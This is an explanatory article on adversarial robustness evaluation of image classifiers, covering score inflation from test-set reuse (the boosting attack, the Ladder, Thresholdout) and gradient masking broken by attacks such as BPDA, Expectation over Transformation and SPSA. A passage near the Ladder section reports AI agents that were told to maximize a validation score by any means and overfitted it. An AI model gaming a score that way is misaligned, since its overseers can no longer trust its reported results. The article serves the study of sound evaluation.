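# Overfitting to test images and overfitting to attack algorithms in adversarial robustness evaluation

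## What a robust accuracy score measures and two ways it can be too high

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, mostly lack it unless their builders take special measures. A classifier that recognizes a photograph of a cat may label it a truck after pixel changes that no person would notice. An adversarial example is an input changed within set limits so that a model gets it wrong. A defense is a model, training method or added component meant to resist such examples. Researchers usually judge a defense by a single number, its robust accuracy, which is roughly the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack.

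A robust accuracy score can be too high for two unrelated reasons. The developers may have chosen the model using the same test images that produce the score. Or the defense may prevent the particular attack algorithm from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

The running example is CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, including cats and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The test set has 10,000 images.

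No classifier can withstand unlimited changes, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The best-known CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker, allows changes of up to 8 to every color value on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and assumes the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. The limit on changes, written ε = 8/255, is small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real attackers poorly,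 but defend them because they make robustness a quantity that one could, in principle, compute.

### Searching for an adversarial example

Random noise is a poor way to look for failures. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs one time in a billion. Testing every permitted variant of an image is also infeasible. Even if color values are limited to whole numbers from 0 to 255, each of the 3,072 values in a photograph has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single photograph has up to about 10^3780 permitted variants. An attack is an algorithm that searches this space within the threat model, usually by using the gradient.

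Write x for the original image, y for its correct class and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model puts less weight on the correct class. The gradient ∇L has one entry for each color value, and the sign of that entry gives the direction in which a small change to the value would raise the loss. One step of projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turns the current image xₜ into the next one:

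xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

The sign function keeps only the direction for each color value, and α is the size of the step. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original image x. The attack repeats this step many times and succeeds if the model mislabels the result. The steps increase the loss, and "descent" in the attack's name refers to lowering the negative of the loss. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) tested CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit with 50 steps of size 2/255 from each of ten random starting points. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε, so it needs much less computation but is much weaker.

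### True and measured robust accuracy

True robust accuracy is the share of images in the population that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. The population is all the images that the test set was sampled from. Measured robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack has run on them. Papers report the measured figure because researchers can't compute the true one when they have only a sample of the population and have tried only some of the allowed changes to each image.

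An adversarial example proves that the model can fail on that image, and anyone can check it. When a search finds none, a longer or better search still might, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), a paper on how to define robustness statistically, points out. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of tested images that the model gets right under every allowed change. Computing that share exactly is generally intractable, and Croce and colleagues point out that for limits like the one above, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

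It is easy to build a model on which the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Suppose the classifier first rounds every color value to one of a few coarse levels. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The PGD step above therefore has zero length, the attack returns its starting point, and measured robust accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy. However, a larger change, still within the limit, can push values over a rounding threshold and change the label. When a model makes its gradients useless to an attack but still has adversarial examples, this is called gradient masking.

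Mądry and colleagues argued from experiments that a failed PGD search deserves considerable trust on a model without such a trick. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they allowed that such a search might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

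Exact methods show that PGD misses some adversarial examples. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used an optimization method that, given enough computing time, either proves a model robust on an image or finds an adversarial example. In every case they reported, it found more errors than PGD did. The difference can be small. Wong and colleagues applied the same method to a small handwritten-digit network they had trained against PGD. The network kept 97.66% accuracy under a PGD attack and 96.7% under exact verification. But the computation took too long for them to verify the network at a perturbation limit three times as large, or to verify networks for anything larger than the digit dataset. For a CIFAR-10 model of the usual size, then, evaluators normally have only the attack's result.

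### Splitting the error

Call the reported score Ŝ: the share of the n test images on which the model withstands attack A. Let S be the share of the whole population on which it would withstand A, and R its true robust accuracy. Then

Ŝ − R = (Ŝ − S) + (S − R)

The identity only subtracts S and adds it back, but the two bracketed terms behave differently. Ŝ − S is called the image term because it depends on which images are in the test set. S − R is called the attack term.

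If the builders fixed the model before anyone ran it on the test images, the image term is zero on average. Each test image is then a random draw on which the model withstands A with probability S, so the score may land above or below S, with a standard error of √(S(1−S)/n) that shrinks as n grows. If a team instead scores many models on the same images and keeps the best, the image term is positive on average, because the team is selecting partly for models that happen to suit those images. Test-point overfitting is the inflation of a score caused by selecting models or settings on the same test inputs. It also shrinks with more images, because the scores then vary less by chance. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) makes the same comparison between test set and population for ordinary error rates, and calls the difference the adaptivity gap.

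The attack term cannot be negative. If the model is correct on an input under every allowed change, it is correct under the particular change that A found. Every input that counts toward R therefore also counts toward S, so S is at least as large as R. Testing on a million new images would give a very precise estimate of S but would not bring S any closer to R. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) draws this contrast in terms of loss. Ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the population, whereas loss measured against one attack is biased downwards. The paper calls the difference the model's obscurity to that adversary.

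A large attack term may have a simple cause, such as a PGD attack with too few steps. If it instead arises because the defense makes the attack fail without removing the adversarial examples, it is attack overfitting. The score alone does not distinguish either case from real robustness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticize current practice for this in *Adversarial Frontiers*, because a high score may reflect either a strong defense or a weak attack.

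### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack and 60% under a PGD attack. If its builders fixed the classifier before testing it, the standard error of the 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) = 0.0049, or about half a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval is about ±1 percentage point, consistent with the "at most ±1%" that Recht and colleagues give for a test set of this size.

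Suppose instead that this classifier is the best of 100, that all 100 would score 60% on the population under this attack, and that their sampling errors are independent. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier's expected score is about 61.2%, with the extra 1.2 points due to chance. The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. Values tabulated in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) imply increases of about 0.8 points for the best of 10 and 1.1 for the best of 50. A hundred candidates is a realistic number. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the 8/255 limit, and their developers probably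 tried many more unpublished variants.

Assuming that the models' scores are independent overstates the winner's expected excess. Models tested on the same images tend to fail on the same hard ones, so a lucky draw of images raises all their scores together. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the 1.2 points. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in their own software, which picked the best of several dozen models for tabular data by test score. The inflation reached 0.27 points, about a fifth of the bound they had calculated without allowing for the shared test data. Differences in quality reduce the excess further, because a model that is clearly better than the others would win without luck. The 1.2 points is therefore close to a ceiling for one round of choosing among 100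 finished models.

For the attack term, suppose that PGD finds an adversarial example for only half of the correctly labeled images that have one. The classifier labeled 9,000 images correctly before the attack, and PGD found adversarial examples for 3,000 of them. Another 3,000 have adversarial examples that PGD missed, so the classifier withstands every allowed change on only 3,000. The reported robust accuracy is 60%, but the correct figure for these images is 30%.

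| Source of error | With 10,000 images | With 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, one model fixed in advance | about ±0.5 points (standard error) | about ±0.25 points |
| Choosing the best of 100 equal, independent models | about +1.2 points | about +0.6 points |
| An attack that misses half of the images it could break | +30 points | +30 points |

The assumption that PGD misses half is invented, and the attack term has no typical size. It was about one point for the digit network above, but it was much larger for PixelDefend, a defense that alters each image before classifying it. Uesato and colleagues ran a stronger attack on PixelDefend and reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75% to below 10%.

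### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

Two established terms from adversarial training sound like the errors above but have different meanings. In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples generated as training proceeds.

Robust overfitting is a decline in robust test accuracy late in adversarial training. In one CIFAR-10 run in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained on a one-step attack such as FGSM suddenly fails against multi-step attacks such as PGD. One FGSM-trained model of Wong and colleagues labeled 85% of unaltered images correctly but none of those altered by PGD.

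In both cases the model really has become less robust and an adequate test detects the loss, but either kind of overfitting can still lead to an inflated score. Developers who respond to robust overfitting by keeping whichever version of the model did best on the test images are selecting on those images, which, as Rice and colleagues warn, "leaks test set information". Catastrophic overfitting can mislead anyone who tests only with the attack used in training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) tracked a CIFAR-10 model as this happened. Around the thirteenth pass over the training data, its accuracy under PGD fell sharply while its accuracy under FGSM jumped, so a developer watching only the FGSM score would have seen an improvement.

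## The view that repeated use of the same test images inflates scores

In the worked example above, choosing the best of 100 finished models added about 1.2 points to the score. That calculation assumed that the developers built all 100 models before seeing any test results. But developers usually test a model and use its score to decide what to build next, and other teams then start from the published models that scored best. Tuning a model's settings directly on the test set is common, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026).

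The strongest argument for distrusting old test sets comes from adaptive data analysis, the study of what happens to statistical guarantees when people choose each new analysis after seeing earlier results on the same data. Hardt and Recht explain in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that, in the worst case, a test set's guarantees no longer hold after about as many tests as it has examples, which is 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

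### Models chosen before testing

For a model fixed before testing, the test images are a random sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent values between 0 and 1, then implies that the model's score on n images differs from its population accuracy by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).

Now suppose that a team chooses k models before testing any of them. The probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is no larger than the sum of the k separate probabilities, a step known as the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the resulting limit:

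Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). The error is of order √(log k / n), so it grows very slowly with k. With 10,000 images, it is 1.4 points for one model and 2.0 points for 100 models. The limit holds for all k scores at once, including the highest.

### Models that depend on earlier scores

The union bound applies only when the list of models does not depend on the test images. A team that designs its second model after seeing the first score has no such list. With 10,000 images, the first score can take 10,001 values, and the team might build a different second model for each.

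Hardt and Recht handle this by drawing the possibilities as a tree. The first model is the root, and each possible score is a branch leading to the model the team would build next. After k rounds the tree holds at most (n+1)ᵏ models. The tree covers how the team would react to any result, so it does not depend on the actual images, and the union bound applies to all the models in it. But the logarithm of (n+1)ᵏ is k·log(n+1), so k is now outside the logarithm and the error can be of order √(k·log n / n).

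The table applies both formulas to a test set of 10,000 images. Each entry is the largest error, in percentage points, that the formula allows with 95% confidence.

| Models tested | All chosen before testing | Each may depend on earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | about 21 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | no guarantee |

Blum and Hardt constructed a case in which scores are inaccurate by nearly as much as the formula allows. They did so because a weak guarantee alone does not prove that scores become inaccurate, since the proof might overestimate the possible error.

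### The boosting attack

Their boosting attack targets the leaderboard of a machine learning competition, and it has nothing to do with adversarial examples. The competition has two classes, and the organizer keeps the test labels secret but reports the score of every submission. The attacker knows nothing about the problem and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k labelings of the test examples, each chosen at random.
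2. Keep the labelings that scored above 50% and discard the rest.
3. For each example, take the label that most of the kept labelings assign to it, and submit the result.

With 4,000 examples, a random labeling scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The labelings that score above 50% average about 50.6%, so each is only slightly better than chance. A majority vote among them is more accurate because their random errors tend to cancel, while their slight bias towards the right answer adds up. After 1,000 submissions, roughly 500 labelings have scored above 50%, and their majority vote matches about 61% of the secret labels. In general, the excess over 50% grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Only the final submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to inflate the score.

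Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard, and averaged the results over five runs. The leaderboard imitated that of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, and reported scores to five decimal places. It greatly overstated the accuracy of the final submission, which stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000 labels. Rounding offered no protection, because the attack works even when the reported scores are off by up to about 1/√n, or 1.6 points for 4,000 labels. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, made the attack more efficient by reversing the labelings that scored below 50% instead of discarding them. On 1,000 examples, the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

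Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a workflow many analysts would recognize can inflate test scores. They generated 10,000 training records and a holdout set, or test set, of the same size. Each record had 10,000 attributes of pure noise and a label decided by a coin flip. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst's only mistake was using the same holdout set to help select the attributes and then to score the classifier.

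Image benchmarks are harder to inflate than these two-class examples. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with m classes the worst possible excess drops to about √(k/(mn)), as long as k is below roughly n/m. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (Acharya and Suresh, 2019) gives an efficient attack that reaches this limit, so with ten classes an attacker needs more queries to inflate a score by the same amount but can still do it.

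Feldman and colleagues also attacked a real benchmark, ImageNet, with 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. They started from a good model's predictions and let the attack choose only between the model's two highest-ranked classes for each image. Even so, the attack gained only about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. They doubt that a well-meaning researcher would do anything so elaborate by accident, which is a fair reason not to treat the worst case as a forecast. Because the bounds establish only how much reuse can inflate scores, finding out how much it has done so requires measurements, such as those on newly collected copies of old test sets.

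### New data, hidden labels and submission limits

The most direct remedy is to use a new test set for every new model. Each model is then independent of the images used to score it, and the simple bound applies again. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of examples needed for T rounds as T·ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²), where δ is the accepted probability of failure. For 100 rounds, an error of at most 2 points and 95% confidence, this is about a million images, or 100 test sets the size of CIFAR-10's. If the developers had chosen all 100 models in advance, one test set of CIFAR-10's size would have been enough.

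Competition organizers try to limit overfitting to the test set by hiding its labels. Kaggle splits the hidden labels into a public part, which produces the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. The private scores are valid because no competitor sees them before the competition ends, so each private part can be used this way only once. The public scores remain vulnerable to the boosting attack, which doesn't require access to the labels.

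Organizers also limit how often a team may submit and round the scores they release. The limit keeps k small, and rounding helps if it is coarser than about 1/√n. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, point out that both measures also hold back honest competitors who want to improve their models. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that adaptive results also stay representative of the population if each query uses only a random part of the data and returns only a few bits.

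None of this is possible for CIFAR-10 as researchers use it today, because its test labels are public and anyone can score as many models as they like.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is the Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm that reveals less about the test set. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a margin η, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the stored score.

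This protects the test set by limiting how many scores can be released. A score cannot exceed 100%, so a margin of 5 points allows only about 20 releases, however many models people submit. After every other submission, competitors learn only that they did not improve by enough. There are therefore far fewer possible histories, and the error bound again depends on k only through a logarithm. Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and that no leaderboard can achieve an error below order (log k / n)^(1/2). Under the boosting attack in their simulation, the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from testing k random labelings.

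The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and a competitor whose model doesn't beat that score learns little about how well the model performs. Blum and Hardt accepted this restriction because, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models.

The guarantee is also loose. Zheng showed that making it ten times as precise takes about a thousand times as much data. For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, Zheng's version of the bound is about 12 points after 100 submissions and 15 points after 10,000. It hardly worsens with more submissions, but it is too wide to separate models that differ by a point or two.

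Zheng found a second weakness, which is that the bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. Someone who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Chaibub Neto and colleagues broke a version of the Ladder without extra accounts, on a small dataset. They simulated 120 records with 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome and used about a third of the records for the public leaderboard. In each of ten rounds, they added the feature that produced the last released improvement. The squared error on the leaderboard fell to about 0.4, although the true value was close to 1. They proposed releasing an average over random resamples of the test data instead of the score.

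In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) found a further limit for leaderboards that rank models on several criteria, because a model that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting of the criteria. The necessary test set still grows only with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but it must grow with √k if the number of criteria grows in proportion to log k. A robustness ranking that lists only ordinary and robust accuracy has a fixed number of criteria, so its test set need only grow with log k, but a ranking that adds many threat models may need a larger one.

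Honest developers seem to lose little under the Ladder. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 classification. Agents that saw only whether each model had beaten the previous best did as well as or better than agents that saw full validation scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed bound on the error ranged from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

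In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents' results were more than 10% better on the validation data than on data they had never used. Developers working on CIFAR-10 have the same access to its test images, but they usually aren't told to maximize the score in this way. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements are following the Ladder without knowing it, which may explain why reuse often does less harm than the theory allows.

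### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout for developers who want feedback on every model. The algorithm keeps the holdout set to itself and answers each request in three steps:

1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

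In the second step, developers learn only that the training score was about right. The noise comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect an output. Because no answer depends much on any one test example, developers cannot learn the peculiarities of the sample. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of requests can be exponential in n, provided the number of models that overfit the training data grows more slowly than n². When they repeated their pure-noise experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

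That experiment used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires. Taken literally, the theorem needs about 14 million holdout examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that answers to 100 requests are accurate to within 10 points, given a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's constants for direct use, but the practical version still has only experimental support, not a proof, at realistic holdout sizes.

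The budget would be a particular problem in adversarial training. Robust accuracy is often far higher on the training images than on the test images, as in the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues documented. Almost every request would then exceed the threshold and use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate need not come from the training set, so it could come from a separate validation set, but this would require still more images.

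### The same bounds for robust accuracy

The argument applies almost unchanged to robust accuracy. If the attack is fixed, including its number of steps and its random starting points, each test image contributes a 1 to the average if the model withstands the attack and a 0 if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that these values be independent and between 0 and 1, so it applies even if each one takes hundreds of gradient computations. The attack must treat every image separately, because a search for a single change that fools the model on the whole test set would make the outcomes dependent on each other.

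All the limits above therefore apply to the image term Ŝ − S, and the boosting attack works here too. If the permitted variants of different test images do not overlap, an attacker can build a classifier that gives each image a random label and all its variants that same label. No permitted change alters the classifier's output, so its robust accuracy equals the accuracy of the random labeling, and a majority vote inflates it as before.

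These bounds do not include the attack term S − R, and none of the remedies reduces it. If someone submitted the color-rounding classifier described earlier, the Ladder would release its inflated PGD score as a genuine record, and later defenses would have to beat that score. The classifier would score similarly on the training and holdout images, so Thresholdout would return the training score as correct.

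## The view that defenses are fitted to the attack used to test them

The color-rounding classifier uses a published technique. Rounding colors to fewer levels was one of five image transformations in a defense paper at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. That year two teams argued that many published defenses have the same flaw as this classifier, in that they keep attacks from finding adversarial examples without removing the examples. Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, defined the problem formally and attacked five defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and broke most of them.

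### Obscurity to an adversary

The definition starts from adversarial risk, which is the loss under the worst allowed change to each image, averaged over the population. Uesato and colleagues write it L(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. Nobody can compute it for a large network, so developers report L̂(θ, f), the average loss on whatever examples an attack f finds. The model's obscurity to that attack is the difference:

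Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, then L(θ) = 1 − R and L̂(θ, f) = 1 − S. Their difference is S − R, so obscurity equals the attack term.

Developers who adjust a defense until it scores well are reducing L̂. They can do so by reducing L, which makes the model more robust, or by increasing obscurity, which only weakens the attack. The score improves either way, so a defense can become fitted to an attack without anyone intending it.

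Obscurity depends on both the attack and the model, and a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If a model has 75% accuracy under one attack and 10% under another, its obscurity to the first attack is at least 65 points, apart from sampling error. Uesato and colleagues also suggest asking, before running any experiment, whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had them. The answer is often clear from the defense's design. For instance, a gradient attack will probably miss them if the defense contains a step with no gradient.

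### The re-evaluations of 2018

Uesato and colleagues attacked four defenses that they suspected of high obscurity and one, adversarial training, that they did not. Accuracy fell most for a denoiser, a neural network that cleans each image before the classifier sees it. The denoiser had won a competition at the NIPS conference, where it withstood more than 100 attacks by people who did not know which defense they faced. In their hardest test, its developers computed adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then passed them through the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues repeated this test on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 2/255, accuracy was 75%. When they then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%.

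PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75% to about 10%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 15% to 0% for a defense that compresses images as JPEG files, and from 36% to about 1% for one that randomly resizes them. Accuracy with adversarial training hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, it was 47% under PGD and 51% under a search that uses no gradients. PGD failed but the search succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

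Athalye and colleagues tested the defenses in all nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed robustness, without a proof, against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers who cannot see the model. They attacked each defense under its paper's own threat model, using between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

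| Defense | What hindered the search | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | A step with no gradient | 0% |
| Image transformations | Steps with no gradient, randomness | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | A step with no useful gradient | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing gradients | 9% |
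| Defense-GAN | Vanishing gradients | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing found | 15% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Defense-GAN protects a classifier of handwritten digits, a much easier task, and the figure for cascade adversarial training was measured at about half the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10. The developers of the detector had not offered it as a defense. For thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, the table gives the accuracy of each defense without adversarial training.

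The two teams' evaluations overlapped on four papers. The teams used different attacks on PixelDefend but measured nearly the same accuracy, and both measured 47% accuracy for adversarial training. The drops in accuracy are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk in one team's code.

### Steps without a gradient

PGD chooses each step using only the gradient at the current image. If that gradient is zero, random or misleading, the search makes no progress. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) named gradient masking and showed a way around it. An attacker can train a substitute model to imitate the target's answers, compute adversarial examples with the substitute's gradients, and use them on the target. Up to 71.25% of these examples fooled a model adversarially trained against small changes, but the attack did not work on a model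 trained against larger changes.

Thermometer encoding is a typical non-differentiable step. It replaces each color value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. As with color rounding, its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Athalye and colleagues get past such steps with a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defense to get the model's output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the problematic step. If the step changes its input only slightly, as rounding does, the attack can compute the gradient as if the step did nothing.

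Suppose the color-rounding classifier rounds pixel values to multiples of 32. A value of 44 becomes 32, and the true gradient is zero. BPDA takes the network's gradient at the rounded image and applies the step to the unrounded one. If that gradient points toward a brighter pixel, three steps of size 2 raise the value to 50. The change is within the limit of 8, and the classifier now rounds the value to 64. Because the approximate gradients are slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps. It must also run the real defense on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes worked far worse or not at all.

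Thermometer encoding's developers tested it with an attack they wrote for it, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50%. BPDA reduced this to 0%. When the developers added adversarial training on examples from their own attack, the reported accuracy rose to 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reaches 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust while raising its reported accuracy by 33 points.

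Uesato and colleagues avoided gradients altogether. Their attack, SPSA, picks a random direction v, in which every color value moves up or down by the same small amount δ. It then compares the loss ℓ on either side of the current image:

slope along v ≈ [ℓ(x + δv) − ℓ(x − δv)] / 2δ

The attack averages thousands of these estimates, up to 8,192 per iteration in the experiments, to decide how to change the image. Because δ is not infinitely small, some changes of that size cross rounding thresholds and show how the output differs on the other side. SPSA needs orders of magnitude more computation than a gradient attack, but it works on the complete defense, and the attacker doesn't need to know which step of the defense has no gradient.

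### Randomness

Some defenses make a random choice every time they classify an image. One resized each ImageNet picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. An ordinary attack computes the gradient for one combination. The resulting change to the image may have no effect under the combination the defense draws next.

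The developers' strongest attack optimized against 21 fixed combinations at once and left an accuracy of 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on all 12,528 combinations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues avoided going through them all by using Expectation over Transformation, which draws random combinations at each step and follows the average gradient, so that the change to the image works for combinations in general. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

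Their result for stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, was flawed. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that Carlini's copy of the defense had left out a step. The real defense averages its output over many random passes. Against a corrected copy with 100 passes, the original attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples computed on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time.

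Dhillon and Carlini took this as a sign of masking. They then took the gradient from the unpruned network and the output from the pruned one, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion was right, but for two years it had depended on an attack that did not work on the real defense. Published attacks therefore need checking too. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because the code for both original papers was public.

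### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend searches for a version of each image to which a generative model of typical images assigns a higher probability, then classifies that version. To compute a gradient through this search, an attack has to multiply the derivatives of all the search's steps, and the product becomes either too small or too noisy to use. If each of 100 steps shrank the gradient by a fifth, only about two ten-billionths of it would remain. If each step enlarged it by a quarter, it would grow about five-billion-fold.

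The PixelDefend paper described an attack on the complete defense as impractical for this reason. But the cleaned image looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues could use BPDA to skip the search when computing the gradient. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which doesn't need derivatives.

Defense-GAN replaces each image with the most similar one that an image generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels, so the gradient had to pass through the generator only once. They found adversarial examples that the generator could produce, so a perfect version of the defense would leave them unchanged. The real defense is imperfect and changed them, so this attack failed. A BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of images, and Defense-GAN is the defense they count as partially broken. The remaining 55% is only an upper bound on its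 true robust accuracy.

Newer defenses clean images with diffusion models, which also work in many steps. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, reports that evaluators again computed wrong gradients through these steps until other researchers supplied a correct method. The review lists gradient masking as an unresolved problem.

### Saturated losses

A defense can also hide its gradients without any unusual component, simply by producing very large numbers. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y for the correct class y. With two classes, the gradient formula given by Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse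 Parameter-free Attacks*, simplifies to

∇L = (1 − p_y) · ∇(z_other − z_y)

The first factor is the probability of the wrong class, which determines the gradient's size. The second is the direction that brings the wrong class closer to being predicted.

Suppose a model gives an image logits of 5 for the correct class and 3 for the other. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.12, and PGD works normally. Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 changes none of its predictions, so it has the same adversarial examples. But the logits are now 500 and 300, and the probability of the wrong class is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

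If the attack maximizes the logit difference z_other − z_y instead, the multiplication makes the gradient 100 times larger. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so it takes the same steps as on the original model. Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the cross-entropy also works. In exact arithmetic, neither change would be necessary, because the factor 1 − p_y is positive and does not affect the signs.

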